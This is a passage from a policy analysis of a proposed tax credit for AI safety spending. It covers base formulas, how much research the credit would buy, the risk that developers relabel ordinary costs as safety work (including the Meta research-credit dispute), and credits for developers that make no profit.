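| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $25.25 million | 25 cents, while spending keeps rising |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $0.25 million | 2.3 cents |
| 25% of the increase over the three-year average (the 1981 formula) | $0.25 million | 4.3 cents |
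| 14% of spending above half the three-year average (today's simplified credit) | $7.14 million | 8.2 cents |
| 25% of spending above a fixed $100 million | $0.25 million | 25 cents |

A fixed base has the advantage that the developer's own decisions never raise it, but it goes out of date. The regular research credit still uses research and sales from the 1980s to set the base for older companies, which helps to explain why the 50% minimum now applies to nearly everyone. A fixed base for AI safety spending would be out of date within a few years. With a base of $100 million, a developer whose safety spending had grown to $700 million would get a credit on $600 million, most of which it might have spent anyway.

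When the base is the previous year's spending, the credit also pays fast-growing developers for increases they had already planned. A developer that planned to double its safety spending from $700 million to $1.4 billion would collect $175 million, while its reward for one more dollar would still be about 2 cents. A developer that halved its spending from $100 million to $50 million and then restored it would earn $12.5 million despite no net increase. A recapture rule could deal with this by making developers repay credits when their spending falls.

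Haykel also describes the $10 million in the example as the part of the developer's income that becomes tax-exempt. An exemption is worth much less than a credit of the same amount. Exempting $10 million from a 21% tax saves $2.1 million, or about 5% of the $40 million the developer spent. A bill would have to specify whether it offered a credit or an exemption.

### How much extra research a credit buys

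Research spending responds to tax credits. According to the Congressional Research Service, older studies found that research spending rises by about 1% when the cost of research falls by 1%, while recent studies found a rise of 2% to 4%. The Service estimates that the existing credit lowers the cost of research by 8.6% and so raises research spending by 8.6% to 34.3%.

The same range gives a rough estimate of how much a credit could raise safety spending at a developer that already spends $700 million a year on it. A lasting subsidy of 2.3 cents per dollar would add between $16 million and $64 million. A flat 25% credit on all safety spending would add between $175 million and $700 million, and would cost the government $219 million to $350 million. The government would pay $1.25 for each extra dollar of safety spending at the low end of the range and 50 cents at the high end. These figures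 assume that safety research responds to subsidies like other research does, and that spending rises in proportion to the subsidy even when the subsidy is large.

A safety credit may increase the amount of work by less than it increases spending. Wages made up 70% of the spending that companies claimed under the research credit in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the credit may partly raise researchers' pay. If a safety credit raised spending by 20% but also raised pay and other costs by 8%, the amount of work would grow by only 11%. Because experienced safety researchers are scarce, a credit is more likely to raise pay in safety than in most research.

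### Relabelling ordinary costs

Companies can also respond to a credit by relabelling ordinary costs as research. If they do, studies that rely on reported spending will overstate how much extra research the credit produces.

The most prominent recent dispute involves Meta, which told the IRS that its AI data centres were an experiment that could fail, the New York Times reported in late September 2026. Meta called them "pilot models" and treated the chips it bought from Nvidia and other suppliers as part of the experiment. Its research credits rose from $0.7 billion in 2023, before it began doing this, to about $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025, according to World Journal's *紐時：Meta利用研究與實驗獎勵避開數十億聯邦稅*, a Chinese-language account of the report. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group, puts the 2025 figure at about a sixth of what the credit appears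 to cost nationwide.

The research credit covers supplies used in research but generally excludes equipment and buildings, so a company that treats $10 billion of chips as equipment gets no credit for them. If it can treat them as experimental supplies, the simplified credit could be worth up to $1.4 billion that year, though the claim would raise the base used to calculate its credit for the next three years.

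Meta defends its tax credit claims by saying that it spent $57 billion on research in 2025 and used incentives Congress created to encourage such investment (Yeni Şafak, *Meta claims billions in tax credits via AI 'experiment' classification*). It also says that the data centres require real experimentation (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*). Building the largest AI clusters does involve some problems that nobody has solved before. But Meta warns in its filings that the IRS could overturn billions of dollars of its tax savings, partly because of uncertainty about its research credits.

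In October a group of Democratic senators told Meta that its use of the research tax credit violated the spirit of the law and perhaps the letter, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions*. More than two dozen House Democrats had already asked the Treasury not to let ordinary data-centre costs qualify. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, who led the letter to Meta, has since drafted a bill that would deny the credit to data-centre investments, and he is due to become chair of the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. A new credit for AI developers would have to pass that committee.

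One disputed case shows how much money can depend on a definition, even one that companies and the IRS have argued over for more than 40 years, but it is not evidence of how common relabelling is.

### Defining safety work

Safety is harder to define than research, and the reward for relabelling would be higher. If a developer that spends $10 billion a year on other research relabelled 1% of it as safety work, it would report another $100 million of safety spending and collect $25 million without changing what it does. A developer that did another $100 million of safety work would get the same credit but pay the other $75 million itself.

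Much of the reclassification could be defensible. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more popular with customers. Securing a model's weights against theft protects both the public and the developer's most valuable asset. A 25% credit would give Anthropic a good reason to count work that serves safety and capability equally as safety work rather than capability work.

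The eight areas in the 25% proposal make this worse, because several of them include ordinary product work. Most software companies have to protect customers' data, and work on human-AI collaboration could include designing a better chat window. Leaving these areas out would focus the credit on research that customers do not already reward. Other areas include work that the research credit excludes. Some work on AI governance, for example, is probably social science, so a safety credit would need its own definition.

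Congress could make relabelling harder in several ways:

- It could pay mainly for work by outsiders, such as universities and independent testers. Their invoices are easier to check than a developer's internal accounts, though outsiders may need access to unreleased models.
- It could require publication, as the 25% proposal does. Haykel expects this to let outsiders judge whether the research is worthwhile. A paper shows that the work took place, but it doesn't show whether it cost $2 million or $20 million.
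- It could ask technical experts to approve projects in advance. The proposal lets the Treasury consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards, but only about definitions, eligibility and publication. Approving each project would make the credit more like a grant.

Compute is the hardest cost to check, because the same computing job can serve both safety and capability. A credit that excluded compute would miss a large part of safety spending and mostly subsidise salaries. Including it would require a clearer rule on rented computers than the research credit has, and a rule for developers that own their chips.

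The tax authority would probably need help with all of this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the existing credit is already costly for the IRS to administer and hard for firms, particularly small ones, to comply with.

### Developers with no taxable profit

A credit against profits tax is worth little to a company that owes none. OpenAI had not yet made a profit when Warren wrote to it in January 2026. Companies can generally use the research credit to cancel at most about 75% of their tax, and can carry the unused part forward for up to 20 years. At a 10% discount rate, a $25 million credit that a developer could not use for eight years would be worth about $11.7 million today.

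A safety credit would favour Google and Meta over developers that do little besides AI, because Google and Meta make large profits from other businesses and could use the credit sooner. But even a profitable company can owe too little tax to use the whole credit. ITEP calculates that Meta's federal income tax for 2025 was $2.8 billion, or 3.5% of its profits.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that operate at a loss. With a refundable credit, the government pays out in cash any part of the credit that exceeds the developer's tax bill. The chip-factory credit already works this way. With a transferable credit, the developer sells the credit to a company that owes tax. If the buyer paid 90 cents on the dollar, a $25 million credit would bring the developer $22.5 million, and the other $2.5 million of public money would go to the buyer.

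Start-ups can already use the research credit against payroll tax, which they owe even without profits, but only if their yearly sales are $5 million or less. The Congressional Research Service lists a wider version of this among its options for reform, which could also help frontier developers because they have large payrolls.

Cash refunds would make relabelling more attractive. When a loss-making developer overstates its safety spending under an ordinary credit, it gains nothing until it makes a profit, and the IRS may have checked the claim by then. With a refund, it could spend the money long before an audit. The government could hold back part of each refund until the developer has published its findings and an independent reviewer has checked the costs, but the delay would make the credit worth less to the companies shortest of cash.
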